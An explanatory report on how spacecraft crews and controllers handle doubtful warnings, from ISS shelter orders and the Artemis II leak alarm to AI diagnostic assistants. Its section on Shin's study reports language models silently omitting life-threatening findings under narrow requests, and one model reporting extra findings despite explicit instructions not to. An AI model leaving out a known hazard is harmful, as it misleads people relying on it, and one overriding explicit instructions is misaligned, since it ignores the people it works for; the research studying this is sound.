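An investigator who knows that a warning was false will find the contrary evidence more obvious than it was at the time. In Hawley's example from the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. The board may still have been right that the evidence existed. To show that the director should have used it, the board would also have to show that he could have found and understood it in the seconds available.

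The Navy's inquiry into the Gettysburg judged the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but it also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it, The War Zone reports. Information aboard a ship can fail to reach the person deciding, and assuming that it did reach them makes almost any mistaken launch look like a failure to weigh evidence.

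The causes given for an accident also depend on who is summarising it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributed the Gettysburg incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the carrier group. It did not mention the IFF and Link 16 failures that the Navy's investigators had documented. Someone who read only this summary would think that people caused the incident rather than software, and might think the opposite after reading only about the faulty software.

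Choosing cases by their outcome can mislead even more. Suppose crews follow a warning system 1,000 times and it is right 990 times. Investigators who examine only the other ten cases will find that following the system led to disaster every time. They would need the 990 to see that a policy of overruling the system might have been worse. Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements in Iraq, two of which hit friendly aircraft. In the other nine, crews who trusted the system were defending people against real missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

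Petrov and the Tupolev's captain both disregarded a machine's output because they trusted something else more. Petrov is famous for his judgement and the captain's decision is listed among the causes of a disaster, but these outcomes don't show which of them reasoned better. Petrov relied on an assumption about American strategy that he could not test, while the captain relied on a controller whom his manual told him to obey.

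A prediction that comes true can also look better in hindsight than it was. One of the Army's investigators told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley claims only that researchers can foresee the kinds of error people will make, not how many or when. To estimate how often crews wrongly defer to warnings, an organisation would have to record what operators saw and did at every warning, including when the outcome was good, as Wickens and colleagues did with air traffic alerts.

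## How do crews in space decide whether to take shelter?

None of the shelter orders and leak warnings below ended in the feared disaster, unlike most of the cases on Earth. They show how crews and controllers act on a doubtful warning, but they are a poor guide to what people would do if the cabin were rapidly losing air.

No documented shelter order appears to have been based on an AI alert. Most of the warnings came from conventional sensors and relay computers or from orbital calculations. In June 2026, NASA ordered crew members to shelter without any alarm because it thought a planned repair was dangerous.

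### Where the crew goes, and who decides

The International Space Station has a Russian segment and a segment that the United States and its partners built, with a hatch between them. The crew can shelter in either segment from trouble in the other, or in the docked spacecraft if both are affected. Those spacecraft can also take them home. Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon, has no second segment or other refuge.

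| Hazard | Where the crew goes | Warning time | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | A docked spacecraft, ready to leave | Up to about two days, but sometimes only hours | Mission control, under rules on collision probability |
| Air leak | On the station, a docked spacecraft or a sealed section; in Orion, into spacesuits and back to Earth | None before the leak starts, and then as long as the air lasts | The crew can start the procedure; mission control helps decide whether to leave |
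| Toxic gas | On the station, the other segment, wearing masks and with the hatch closed | None before the gas escapes | The crew can start the procedure; mission control decides when to return |
| Solar particles | A well-shielded part of the station; in Orion, a shelter made from stowed equipment | Usually tens of minutes, as radiation rises gradually | Mission control, on the advice of radiation specialists |

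Written flight rules settle many of these decisions in advance. The crew has no instrument to check a debris warning, so mission control decides, and the crew shows no automation bias by obeying. Any bias would lie with the controllers or the people who wrote the rules. When the station's own sensors raise an alarm, the crew can judge more for itself and can follow an emergency procedure without waiting for the ground.

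According to NASA's *How do we protect the astronauts from space radiation?*, specialists at Johnson Space Center recommend measures against radiation to the flight surgeon, the doctor who works with mission control. The specialists may suggest that the crew avoid thinly shielded areas, build a shelter or come in from a spacewalk.

### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

Water carries heat from the station's US modules to heat exchangers on the outside, where ammonia absorbs it. If a heat exchanger fails, ammonia can flow into the water loop and from there into the cabin (Bergin, 2015, *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication*). A rising water level in the loop is one possible sign of such a leak.

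At about 09:00 GMT on 14 January 2015, four measurements went "off scale" and an alarm indicated that water was building up in one of the two cooling loops, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *False Alarm Sends USOS ISS Crewmembers to Russian Segment*. Barry Wilmore, Terry Virts and Samantha Cristoforetti put on masks and moved into the Russian segment, which has a different type of cooling system. Controllers began shutting down equipment in the Node 2 module, where the trouble seemed to be.

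The first checks indicated no leak, and mission control let the three astronauts return. Shortly afterwards, controllers saw the cabin air pressure rise, which could also mean ammonia was leaking in. They sent the astronauts back to the Russian segment, and this time the crew closed the hatch behind them, according to AFP's *Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station* (2015).

While they waited, Jim Kelly in Houston told Wilmore by radio that controllers were "not entirely convinced" of a leak. Sensor problems, relay computers and thermal effects might have combined to look like one. Later that morning he reported that nearly all the data looked normal and that the case for a false indication was getting stronger. At 16:00 GMT the station's programme manager, Mike Suffredini, briefed reporters.

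After several hours, engineers traced the alarm to a multiplexer-demultiplexer, a computer that relays data from the station's equipment. A transient error had made it send data that happened to look like an ammonia leak. Controllers switched it off and on again, and the false readings disappeared. At 20:05 GMT the astronauts went back in, still wearing masks, and found no ammonia when they sampled the air.

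NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) gives the time of the alarm as 3:58 am Central, or 09:58 GMT, an hour later than SpacePolicyOnline, AFP and Bergin do. The report probably labels an Eastern time as Central, since 3:58 am Eastern is 08:58 GMT. Its time for the final return, 2:06 pm Central, or 20:06 GMT, agrees with the other sources to within a minute. About 11 hours therefore passed between the alarm and the final return, not the 10 hours implied by the report's times.

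Going to the Russian segment was sound policy because ammonia can kill and the astronauts could get away from it by losing only a day's work. Suffredini said the crew had to turn off some freezers for a time but no research was lost. Bergin notes that alarms on the station are almost always false, but the cost-loss calculation still favours leaving when the hazard is lethal and taking shelter causes little disruption.

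However, the evidence was weaker than it looked. If all four abnormal measurements passed through the same relay computer, they deserved little more weight than one. The rise in cabin pressure is harder to explain. It may also have been a data error, or it may have been real, since controllers were shutting down cooling equipment and air in a sealed cabin gains pressure as it warms. If warming did raise the pressure, the response to the first alarm produced the evidence that seemed to confirm it. The public explanation of the relay fault does not establish whether the rise was real.

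The air sample provided a check independent of the relay computer, and the masks protected the astronauts while they took it. Reports mention no such sample before their first, brief return. Sampling then might have prevented the second evacuation, although controllers would still have had to take a rise in cabin pressure seriously.

Russia's space agency told news outlets in Moscow that day that ammonia had leaked, while NASA said it had no data to confirm that. The Russian statement is the day's clearest candidate for automation bias. A small chance of a leak was enough to justify moving the crew, but announcing that one had occurred required much stronger evidence. It is unclear whether the Russian officials simply accepted the alarm's diagnosis or had other reasons for the statement.

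### The Artemis II leak warning

In April 2026 four astronauts flew round the Moon in Orion on Artemis II, the first crewed flight there since 1972. On the second day they were still in a long orbit around the Earth and had to fire the main engine to leave it. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) lists the burn's planned start as 7:49 pm Eastern time on 2 April and its length as 5 minutes 49 seconds.

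The warning "cabin leak suspected" appeared at about 7:34 pm, based on pilot Victor Glover's recollection that it came about 15 minutes before the burn (Dobrijevic, *'Cabin leak suspected'*, 2026). Glover was speaking at a festival six months later, but his crewmate Jeremy Hansen had given a similar account soon after the burn, saying the message came with less than 20 minutes to go (Folhapress, *Mensagem de alerta causou 'pequena surpresa' a astronautas da Artemis 2*, 2026).

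The astronauts had to consider whether to go ahead with the burn or put on their spacesuits and work out how to get home within a day. They checked the cabin pressure, which was good, and Houston confirmed the reading. Michigan Public's *NASA's Artemis II has left Earth's orbit* (2026) reports that controllers also found the temperature stable. Flight director Judd Frieling said that they "quickly knew that there was no leak". The burn went ahead as planned and ended at about 7:55 pm.

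Glover thought that the same warning five minutes later might have prevented the burn, according to MeteoWeb's *Luna, "sospetta perdita nella cabina"* (2026). That warning would have come at 7:39 pm, ten minutes before the burn. Either Glover was less sure than Frieling that a false alarm could be recognised quickly, or he was allowing time for the crew and controllers to agree on a decision once they had the evidence.

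The crew had been trying to adjust the temperature in a cabin that Glover called very cold, so cooling was a plausible, harmless cause of the alarm, and the temperature was worth checking. The remarks quoted by Folhapress and Michigan Public don't include a cause.

As on the invented station, a normal reading was better evidence against a fast leak than against a slow one. A leak of 0.1 millimetres of mercury per minute would have lowered the pressure by only 1 millimetre in the ten minutes before the burn, but by more than 100 over the following day. A regulator could also have kept the pressure steady during a leak by adding reserve gas. Controllers can check for that by monitoring the spacecraft's gas use. Frieling's confidence suggests that they had more evidence than one steady reading.

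Mission control in Houston receives its pressure readings by radio from sensors on board, so its display and the crew's may have drawn on the same sensor. Houston's agreement with the crew was therefore not necessarily an independent check, but Houston could still contribute engineers who knew the sensors and how they fail.

The Artemis II crew were right to check first, for the same reasons that Wilmore and his crewmates were right to move first in 2015. Wilmore's crew could go to the Russian segment and come back. If the Artemis II crew had abandoned the burn on the alarm alone, they might have lost the flight to the Moon, and they had a few minutes to check the alarm before deciding. *Scare on the Moon* reports that a later alert, in the middle of the crew's sleep period, suggested Orion was leaking propellant. The commander, Reid Wiseman, again had the data reviewed before anyone acted,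 and that alert also proved false.

Some press reports wrongly put the leak warning after the burn. Glavred's *Жахливе попередження*, a Ukrainian article that cites the Daily Mail, places it 20 minutes after the engine fired, as does the Saudi newspaper Okaz. They apparently misreported Hansen's statement that the warning came "less than 20 minutes" before the burn. The mistake changes the decision the crew faced. Before the burn, they could stay near the Earth and come down within a day. Afterwards, their path would take them round the Moon before bringing them home, so learning that the alarm was false could no longer have affected whether they went.

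### Why debris warnings come too late

If the probability of a collision exceeds the station's limit of 1 in 10,000 and controllers cannot move the station, they shelter the crew. Howorth explains that controllers sometimes can't move it because planning a burn took too long. The station's engines are on different modules and visiting spacecraft, and all except the Space Shuttle, which could respond faster, needed a planning procedure of more than 28 hours. Houston and Moscow had to agree on the burn and check that it would not put the station in the path of another object.

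Predictions can change a lot in 28 hours because the thin upper atmosphere drags on the station and the debris around it. Small, light objects are the hardest to predict. In June 1999, early calculations based on bad data gave collision probabilities as high as 1 in 100, and the station's first attempt at an avoidance manoeuvre then failed. NASA and its partners tightened their procedures, and controllers came to require that a probability pass quality tests before they act on it. Early in the programme, Houston had also sent Moscow so many notices of close approaches that they overworked the staff, so the partners became more selective about which ones to send.

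On 12 March 2009 a collision probability failed those tests, and the crew took shelter anyway. The object was a weight of less than a kilogram on a metre of cable, left over from a satellite launch in 1993. *RED threshold late notice conjunction threat misses ISS* (Bergin, 2009) quotes the internal memos. The first, sent 42 hours before closest approach, described the threat as a low concern, and for a while the predicted miss distance grew with each update. Then the trackers found that they had been modelling the pressure of sunlight on the object incorrectly. By the time they had a corrected prediction, which put the object about 5 kilometres from the station at its closest, the deadline for a manoeuvre had passed.

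By Thursday morning the calculated collision probability was about 1 in 4,300. The memos call it "invalid" because the object's predicted position along its path kept changing by more than the rules allowed. The plan was still to have the three crew members in the Soyuz by 16:35 GMT, about five minutes before closest approach, and to keep them there until at least five minutes after it. *Station Astronauts Take Shelter from Space Debris* reports, citing NASA, that the crew did not fully close the hatches between the Soyuz and the station.

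NASA was right not to wait for a better number. The quality tests keep controllers from making an unnecessary manoeuvre, which takes more than a day to plan and uses fuel, whereas sheltering in the Soyuz takes only a few minutes. The most misleading output in this case was the reassurance of "low concern" in the first memos. If controllers had stopped checking then, they would have had no reason to move the crew. They avoided an omission error because they kept asking for new tracking data.

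In April 2011 controllers had enough notice to move the station. A fragment of the satellite Cosmos 2251 was due to pass it more than 40 times in about two days, and the pass that worried them most changed as new data came in. Some of the collision probabilities Howorth lists are above 1 in 10,000, and the highest is about 1 in 7,000. A small manoeuvre that changed the station's speed by half a metre per second dealt with the most dangerous passes. In June that year controllers learned of another object too late for a manoeuvre, and the six people on board waited in two Soyuz spacecraft while it passed a few hundred metres away.

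The next late warning, in March 2012, concerned an object that trackers had followed only since the previous morning. ESA, the European Space Agency, gave its expected distance as 23 kilometres. The six crew members got up an hour early, entered their two Soyuz spacecraft and came out when Houston gave the all-clear. Howorth notes that the calculation had given high collision probabilities even for objects more than 100 kilometres away, which he lists among the problems that make correct decisions difficult.

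Late notice no longer always rules out a manoeuvre. In 2011 Howorth listed short-notice manoeuvres of the station as a future improvement, and by September 2020 controllers could perform them. After a late warning that month, they sent the three crew members to the Russian segment, close to their Soyuz, and then fired the engines of a docked cargo ship for 150 seconds. According to NASA's *Station Boosts Orbit to Avoid Space Debris*, the burn was at 5:19 pm Eastern time, 62 minutes before closest approach. The crew's move protected them in case the burn failed.

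With more notice, crews do not have to shelter. NASA's *Station Maneuvers to Avoid Orbital Debris* (2025) describes how, in April 2025, controllers used a planned manoeuvre to move the station away from a fragment of a Chinese rocket.

A satellite that has just broken up is a harder case, because trackers do not yet know where the pieces are going. On 15 November 2021 a Russian weapons test destroyed the old satellite Cosmos 1408, leaving about 1,500 pieces, according to Digital Trends' *Space station forced to dodge orbital debris on Monday night*. Three people took shelter in the Soyuz and four in SpaceX's Crew Dragon. Payload's *ISS Initiates Safe Haven Procedures* reports that controllers expected debris at 07:06 GMT and again from 08:38, about one station orbit later. Controllers kept some modules sealed even after the crew had left the capsules.

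On 26 June 2024 a disused Russian satellite, Resurs-P1, broke into about 100 pieces large enough to track. Aviation Week's *ISS Crew Shelters Briefly After Russian Satellite Breakup* puts the breakup at about noon Eastern time and the order to shelter late that day. Nine people on the station took shelter in three kinds of capsule. Controllers could not have reliably calculated the collision risk from each fragment in time, so they acted on the known breakup instead of a probability threshold.

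Nothing hit the crew in any of these events, as expected with limits this low. If the probability of a collision were 1 in 4,300 each time, a crew could shelter a thousand times and still have about a 79% chance of never seeing one. The policy is sound only if the calculated probabilities are about right and sheltering protects the crew. Sheltering in a docked capsule protects them if debris punctures a module, but debris could also hit the capsule, which would leave them without a way home.

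### The disputed repair of June 2026

Cracks in the transfer tunnel between Russia's Zvezda module and a port for cargo ships have leaked air since 2019. Russian crews have managed them by applying sealant and keeping the tunnel closed when they don't need it. In March 2026, a NASA official told Congress that the leaks had stopped. A month later, Bob Cabana, who chairs NASA's advisory committee for the station, reported that the US and Russian sides still disagreed about how serious the cracks were, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026).

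In the first week of June, Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, measured a leak of two pounds of air per day. The station holds roughly 1,200 kilograms of air, so this leak would lower the pressure by about half a millimetre of mercury per day. The alarm on the invented station, set at 1 millimetre per minute, would sound only if the leak were about 2,500 times faster. People found the leak by watching the pressure trend and inspecting the tunnel.

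Mission control ordered the crew to shelter because of a planned repair, not the leak itself. Roscosmos decided to cut away a bracket on Friday 5 June to reach a suspected crack, and NASA said the method could have raised the risk to the surrounding structure. At 9:03 am Eastern time, mission control told five of the seven people on board to take safe haven in the Crew Dragon. They included the Russian cosmonaut Andrey Fedyaev, who had arrived in it, and the NASA astronaut Chris Williams, who had arrived in a Soyuz. Sergey Kud-Sverchkov and Sergei Mikaev stayed behind to do the repair, with the Soyuz as their refuge.

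Roscosmos then paused the work to take more measurements. Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026) reports that the safe haven ended at around 10:30 am, so it would have lasted about an hour and a half. Astronomy's *ISS crew back to normal after emergency shelter order* (2026) says it lasted roughly two hours, perhaps because NASA announced the end later than it happened.

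Automation bias cannot explain this order, because no automated system had recommended it. Engineers at two agencies disagreed about the danger in the tunnel. They did not have to agree before moving the crew, since even a modest chance that NASA's engineers were right justified 90 minutes in a capsule. Cutting the bracket required much more certainty because it was irreversible. Unlike a crew threatened by debris, the people on the station could also avoid the danger by leaving the bracket alone.

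The order may have helped bring that about. Newswav's *Russia Plans Shift In Use Of ISS Module After Ongoing Safety Concerns* quotes an unnamed NASA source who feared "a very high probability of a bad outcome" and said the shelter order made Roscosmos back off. Officially, NASA said only that it strongly supported the decision to pause. A single anonymous source is weak evidence of what changed Roscosmos' mind. But if the source is right, the order put pressure on Roscosmos as well as protecting the crew, so it would be misleading to count it as a response to a warning.

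### Orion's radiation alarms

Eruptions on the Sun can eject particles at close to the speed of light. The Earth's magnetic field shields the station from most of them, but a crew on the way to the Moon has to rely on its spacecraft. Six sensors in Orion's cabin measure the dose rate, and the astronauts also wear personal dosimeters. If the level rises, Orion displays a warning and sounds an alarm.

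NASA describes two thresholds. At the lower one, a caution, specialists watch the readings more closely and consult the medical and flight teams. At the higher one, they recommend that the crew take shelter. The crew then builds the shelter by taking equipment out of the storage bays and fixing it along the thinly shielded parts of the cabin. Draft flight rules that SpaceNews reported would have the astronauts shelter in two of the emptied bays.

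A caution that comes before the order to act gives people time to examine the evidence. A solar particle event allows for this because, unlike a large air leak, it does little harm in the minutes that a check takes. Stuart George, a radiation analyst at NASA, compares it to sitting in a bathtub that gradually fills with water. George says the crew can go on working once the extra shielding is in place, so a false alarm wastes little more than the effort of moving the equipment.

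Readings differ across the cabin because some sensors have more mass around them. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight, dose rates in the Earth's inner radiation belt differed by up to a factor of four between locations. The crew acts on the highest reading (Whitman, 2025, *NASA Space Radiation Analysis Group Moon to Mars Radiation Protection Gaps*). This rule protects whoever is in the place with the most radiation, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the six sensors wrongly read high on 1 day in 1,000, at least one would do so on about 6 days in 1,000.

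A crew member who sees one high reading and five lower ones can't conclude that the high sensor is broken, because it may be the least shielded. How the readings change over time is more informative. In a real radiation event, all six should rise, though by different amounts, while a fault would usually affect only one. The personal dosimeters are a further check because they don't depend on the cabin sensors.

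NASA trusts forecasts less than measurements. Whitman argues that if no eruption has happened yet, a crew should go ahead with a spacewalk or other important task whatever the forecast, because they may well finish before one occurs. Astronauts in Orion can build their shelter within 30 minutes, and moonwalkers must stay within an hour of their lander. If crews can respond that fast, acting on every doubtful forecast would mean cancelling many spacewalks for little reduction in radiation exposure. Artemis II was to test the shelter procedure in flight, but NASA cut the demonstration short, according to Fierce Sensors' *NASA shortens key radiation shielding demo on Artemis II flight*.

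### What a crew would lose without mission control

Mission control helped end every one of these alerts. It can do the same for a crew on the Moon, because a radio signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to get there. A signal to Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. A crew there would wait about 6 to 44 minutes for an answer, plus the time people on Earth needed to work it out.

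If Orion's leak warning had come 15 minutes before a burn at Mars, with the planets far apart, Houston's answer would have arrived about half an hour too late. With the planets at their closest, the engineers would have had about nine minutes to study the data before they had to reply. The astronauts would still have had their own pressure display, which showed the same good reading that Houston saw, but they would have lost the help of people who could judge whether a steady reading was enough to overrule the alarm. A crew without that help might defer to the warning because it felt unable to justify ignoring it, or dismiss it because so many earlier ones had been false.

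Even far from Earth, the crew could have handled the 2015 alarm by putting on masks and leaving the US segment without asking anyone. Once they were safe, it would have made little difference whether engineers took eleven hours or twelve to find the faulty relay. On a spacecraft with a single cabin and one cooling system, however, the crew would have nowhere safe to wait, so they would have to wear masks until engineers on Earth replied or diagnose the fault themselves.

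Communication delay therefore matters most when an action can't be undone and the crew must decide before the ground can reply. Flight rules could specify what the crew should do, as they already do for debris, but somebody would have to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to overrule an alarm. The crew would also need the authority to act on that evidence.

The station's radiation detector has an alarm that sounds when the dose rate reaches a level at which the crew may need shelter. NASA calls this alarm especially important if the crew loses contact with the ground. A crew at Mars would lose much of the help that comes before an alarm, because most of the instruments that watch the Sun are near the Earth or on the line between the Earth and the Sun. Whitman notes that these would not be sufficient for a crew at Mars, which may face a different side of the Sun.

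Whitman's list of the gaps NASA still had in July 2025 includes forecasting without help from Earth and placing detectors at Mars before the crew arrives. One proposal is to mount particle detectors on the outside of the spacecraft and have an onboard model make a forecast from their readings. Forecasters on Earth, who now compare several models with images of the Sun, would see that forecast only minutes later. Until they replied, the crew could check it only against readings from the cabin's dosimeters, which measure radiation that has already arrived.

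## What changes when AI produces the alert?

A crew using the onboard radiation model proposed for Mars would still have to weigh its alert against whatever else they could observe, as they would with a conventional alarm. The main difference is that they could learn less about the alert itself, because they could not trace it to a fixed limit. A language model might also give a convincing reason for a false alert.

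### Faults outside the training data

Suppose an assistant on the invented station diagnoses faults by comparing how likely each fault on a list is to produce the current readings. A failed carbon dioxide scrubber, which removes the gas from the air, would produce readings like these 20% of the time. A failed oxygen generator would produce them 0.8% of the time, and a blocked filter 0.2%. These percentages add up to 21, and the scrubber accounts for 20 of them. If the three faults are equally common, the assistant therefore reports a scrubber failure with a probability of 95%.

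Now suppose the real fault isn't on the list, and the readings fit every listed fault 2,000 times worse. The three figures become 0.01%, 0.0004% and 0.0001%. The scrubber's share is still 20 out of 21, so the screen still shows 95%. Many learned classifiers turn their scores into shares that add up to 100% in this way, which is one reason they can fail on an unfamiliar hazard without showing any sign of it.

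The designers could have added "something else" to the list of faults. If they had assumed it was as common as the other faults and produced such readings 0.1% of the time, the probability assigned to the scrubber would have dropped to 9%. But they would have had to guess the 0.1%, because there is no data on faults that haven't happened yet.

Another kind of detector learns only what normal readings look like and flags any departure from them. It can catch a fault nobody has seen before, but can't identify it. It may also flag a harmless change, such as a newly docked spacecraft. With either kind, the crew can compare the raw readings with the usual pattern of the fault shown on the screen. If a failed scrubber normally raises both humidity and carbon dioxide, and the humidity hasn't changed, the 95% figure deserves little trust.

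### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 95 of every 100 alerts marked "95%" are real. A system that was well calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated in use just because the hazard is rarer there.

For example, engineers might train a leak detector on equal numbers of records with and without leaks, because real leaks are too rare to learn from. If the detector then gives a 95% probability of a leak, that figure assumes even odds, so it means the sensor reading is 19 times as likely with a leak as without one. On the invented station, a leak occurs on only 1 day in 10,000, so the true probability is about 0.19%. That is still above the 0.01% limit for sheltering, so the crew should go to the docked spacecraft. But 95% is also far above the 20% limit for abandoning the station, so a crew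 that took it at face value might leave a station with no leak.

A crew would need many alerts to discover such an error from experience. Suppose a model gives each of ten alerts a 90% chance of being real, and seven turn out to be real. If the model were perfectly calibrated, seven or fewer would be real about 7% of the time, so ten alerts wouldn't settle whether the model is overconfident.

Forecasts of solar particle events are especially hard to test because large events are rare. Suppose a dangerous event begins during 1 spacewalk in 200, and a machine-learning forecast warns of 80% of these events but also gives a false warning before 5% of the other spacewalks. In 1,000 spacewalks, the forecast would catch four of five events and give about 50 false warnings, so only about 7% of its warnings would be real. Engineers would also struggle to confirm the 80% detection rate from five events,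 because a forecast that detects only half of all events would still catch at least four out of five about 19% of the time.

Whitman's rule is that a crew should ignore forecasts until an eruption has happened, so a machine-learning forecast would not change the decision to start a spacewalk, however high its confidence level. The forecast could matter more after an eruption, when the crew has to decide whether to start building a shelter before the cabin sensors respond.

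A well-calibrated system must sometimes report that it is unsure, which creates a different problem. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with an AI assistant that showed how likely each diagnosis was. Participants did significantly worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, although detailed explanations with numerical likelihoods helped. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since an uncertain diagnosis gives people less information. The experiment compared levels of uncertainty, so it can't show how people respond when the stated likelihood is wrong.

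### A fluent explanation of a false alert

A conventional leak alarm might show only "LEAK". A language model given the same alarm could add that the leak is probably in the aft module, at the hatch seal, where repeated heating and cooling has worn the rubber. The extra detail makes the message more believable but less likely to be true. If the probability of a leak after the alarm is 9%, half of all leaks are in the aft module, and a third of those are at the hatch seal, the probability of a leak at that seal is 1.5%.

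The explanation is also not an independent check on the alarm if the model wrote it from that alarm and the same sensor data. If the pressure sensor has drifted, a model asked "Why is the pressure falling?" may give a plausible explanation even though the cabin pressure is steady.

People seem to find such explanations persuasive. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which nonexperts judged whether images of moles showed cancer. Every kind of AI explanation made them more accurate, largely because they tended to defer to the AI. Explanations from a large language model were especially persuasive and made participants more confident.

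Deferring was a good strategy for the nonexperts on average, because the AI was evidently better at the task than they were. It might also be a good strategy for a crew that rarely handles cooling faults. But a fluent explanation may be just as persuasive when the alert is false, and the crew would then miss a reason for doubt that a bare, puzzling message might have given them.

### Hazards that nobody asked about

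A crew member who asks an assistant about one fault may get a good answer that leaves out another hazard. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured this effect by giving language models the same radiology cases with different instructions. Each of the 64 constructed cases was a written description of a scan that included a lung nodule (a small growth) and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped around a collapsed lung. One instruction asked for all significant findings, another asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strictest told the model to report only the nodule.

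| Model | Asked for all findings | Asked for a nodule work-up | Told to report only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the model reported the dangerous finding. The zeros under the strictest instruction mainly show that the models followed it. The results for the nodule work-up are more worrying because that request is ordinary and doesn't forbid the model to mention anything else. In a second scoring, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the work-up in about nine cases out of ten but left out the dangerous finding in about eight out of ten, so someone who graded them only on the nodule would have thought they did well.

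Shin calls the difference between the open and the narrow request the inattentional gap, after inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else. In the best-known medical example, which Shin cites, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules did not report a gorilla picture that researchers had added to the scan. The gap counts only findings that the same model reports when the request is open, so it excludes those the model could not identify.

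The effect also appeared with images. Shin made 48 test pictures by adding a disc or a yellow star to 12 chest images in varying positions, then asked the four models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. When counting ribs, neither OpenAI model ever mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenarios, perhaps because the hazards were more conspicuous.

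A narrow question also tends to produce a short answer, which leaves less room for other findings. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never included the dangerous finding. With three questions, the average rose to 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku reported the finding in 88% of cases. But the OpenAI models still left it out, so length can't fully explain the omissions.

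Larger and newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 reported none of the dangerous findings under either narrow instruction, although many of its responses were empty, leaving only nine usable pairs of answers for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83% and 96%, and it reported 96% even when Shin forbade it to mention other findings and told it that doing so would count as failure. The gap depends on the model, so a crew could not assume that a capable assistant would be free of it.

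These results matter for reliance because a crew may take an assistant's silence about other hazards as reassurance. Suppose a second hazard is present in 1 case in 100. If the assistant would mention it only 8% of the time after a narrow question, its silence lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.92%, which should barely reassure the crew. After an open request that gets the assistant to mention nearly every hazard, the same silence would be strong evidence that there is no second hazard.

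Shin also gave each narrow report by GPT-4o mini to a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the original description and an instruction to look for critical omissions. The second model found the missing hazard in all 24 cases. It also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases without a hazard, though none of the three alerts included an invented dangerous finding. If the false-alert rate stayed the same and only 1 report in 1,000 omitted a real hazard, fewer than 1% of the second model's alerts would be real, and its users might well stop reading them.

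The study has several weaknesses. Shin is its only author, and language models scored most of the answers, with Shin spot-checking some. Both scoring models were also being tested, although Claude Haiku's results did not change when Shin left out its own scores. Two of the 12 chest images were not X-rays and two were duplicates, but the direction of the results was the same without them. The study measured what the models left out, but no human operators took part, so it could not show whether a doctor or an astronaut would have noticed the omissions.

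### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

Daphne-AT is a virtual assistant for astronauts who can't wait for help from mission control. Daniel Selva's group at Texas A&M University built it with NASA funding to detect and diagnose faults in life-support equipment and help the crew fix them. According to Texas A&M Engineering, it alerts the crew when readings such as the oxygen concentration are outside their normal range. Its answers come mostly from a knowledge graph, a database of several hundred linked entries on equipment, known faults and repair procedures (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022, *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*).

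Daphne's alerts are therefore close to a conventional alarm's, and its diagnoses depend heavily on recognising known signs of a fault. In an interview in TWiT's *This Week in Space 175 Transcript* (2025), Selva said that a large language model now answers users' questions, whereas earlier versions relied on templates. He thinks that restricting the answers to the knowledge graph helps to control invented ones. Results for Daphne might not apply to a language model that diagnosed faults on its own.

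*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, by Josan, Dutta and colleagues, describes the first laboratory experiment, which had 12 participants with an average age of about 25 and backgrounds in science or engineering. Each participant worked in a virtual model of NASA's HERA habitat and faced five life-support faults with Daphne and five without it.

| Measure | With Daphne | Without Daphne | p-value |
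|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situational awareness (self-rated) | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

Participants also resolved the faults faster with Daphne. The gain in situational awareness, or how well people felt they understood what was happening, was not statistically significant. More than 70% of participants considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy.

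The size of the improvement depends on what participants had without Daphne. Selva said in the interview that they had a manual of about ten pages covering the equipment, its typical faults and the repairs. Searching an unfamiliar manual under time pressure is slow, so almost any tool that found the right page would have helped.

### Daphne-AT with crews in HERA

HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog, is a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live in isolation for 45 days. In the first mission with the assistant Daphne, from October to December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne's help and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, again with Daphne's help on half.

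Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne made no significant difference to how long people in HERA took to resolve faults. The participants included engineers, pilots and other professionals, who had more training than the students and weeks to learn both the assistant and the habitat. When they worked without Daphne, they also had a one-page emergency chart based on those used on the International Space Station. It lists the signs of each fault beside its cause and repair procedure.

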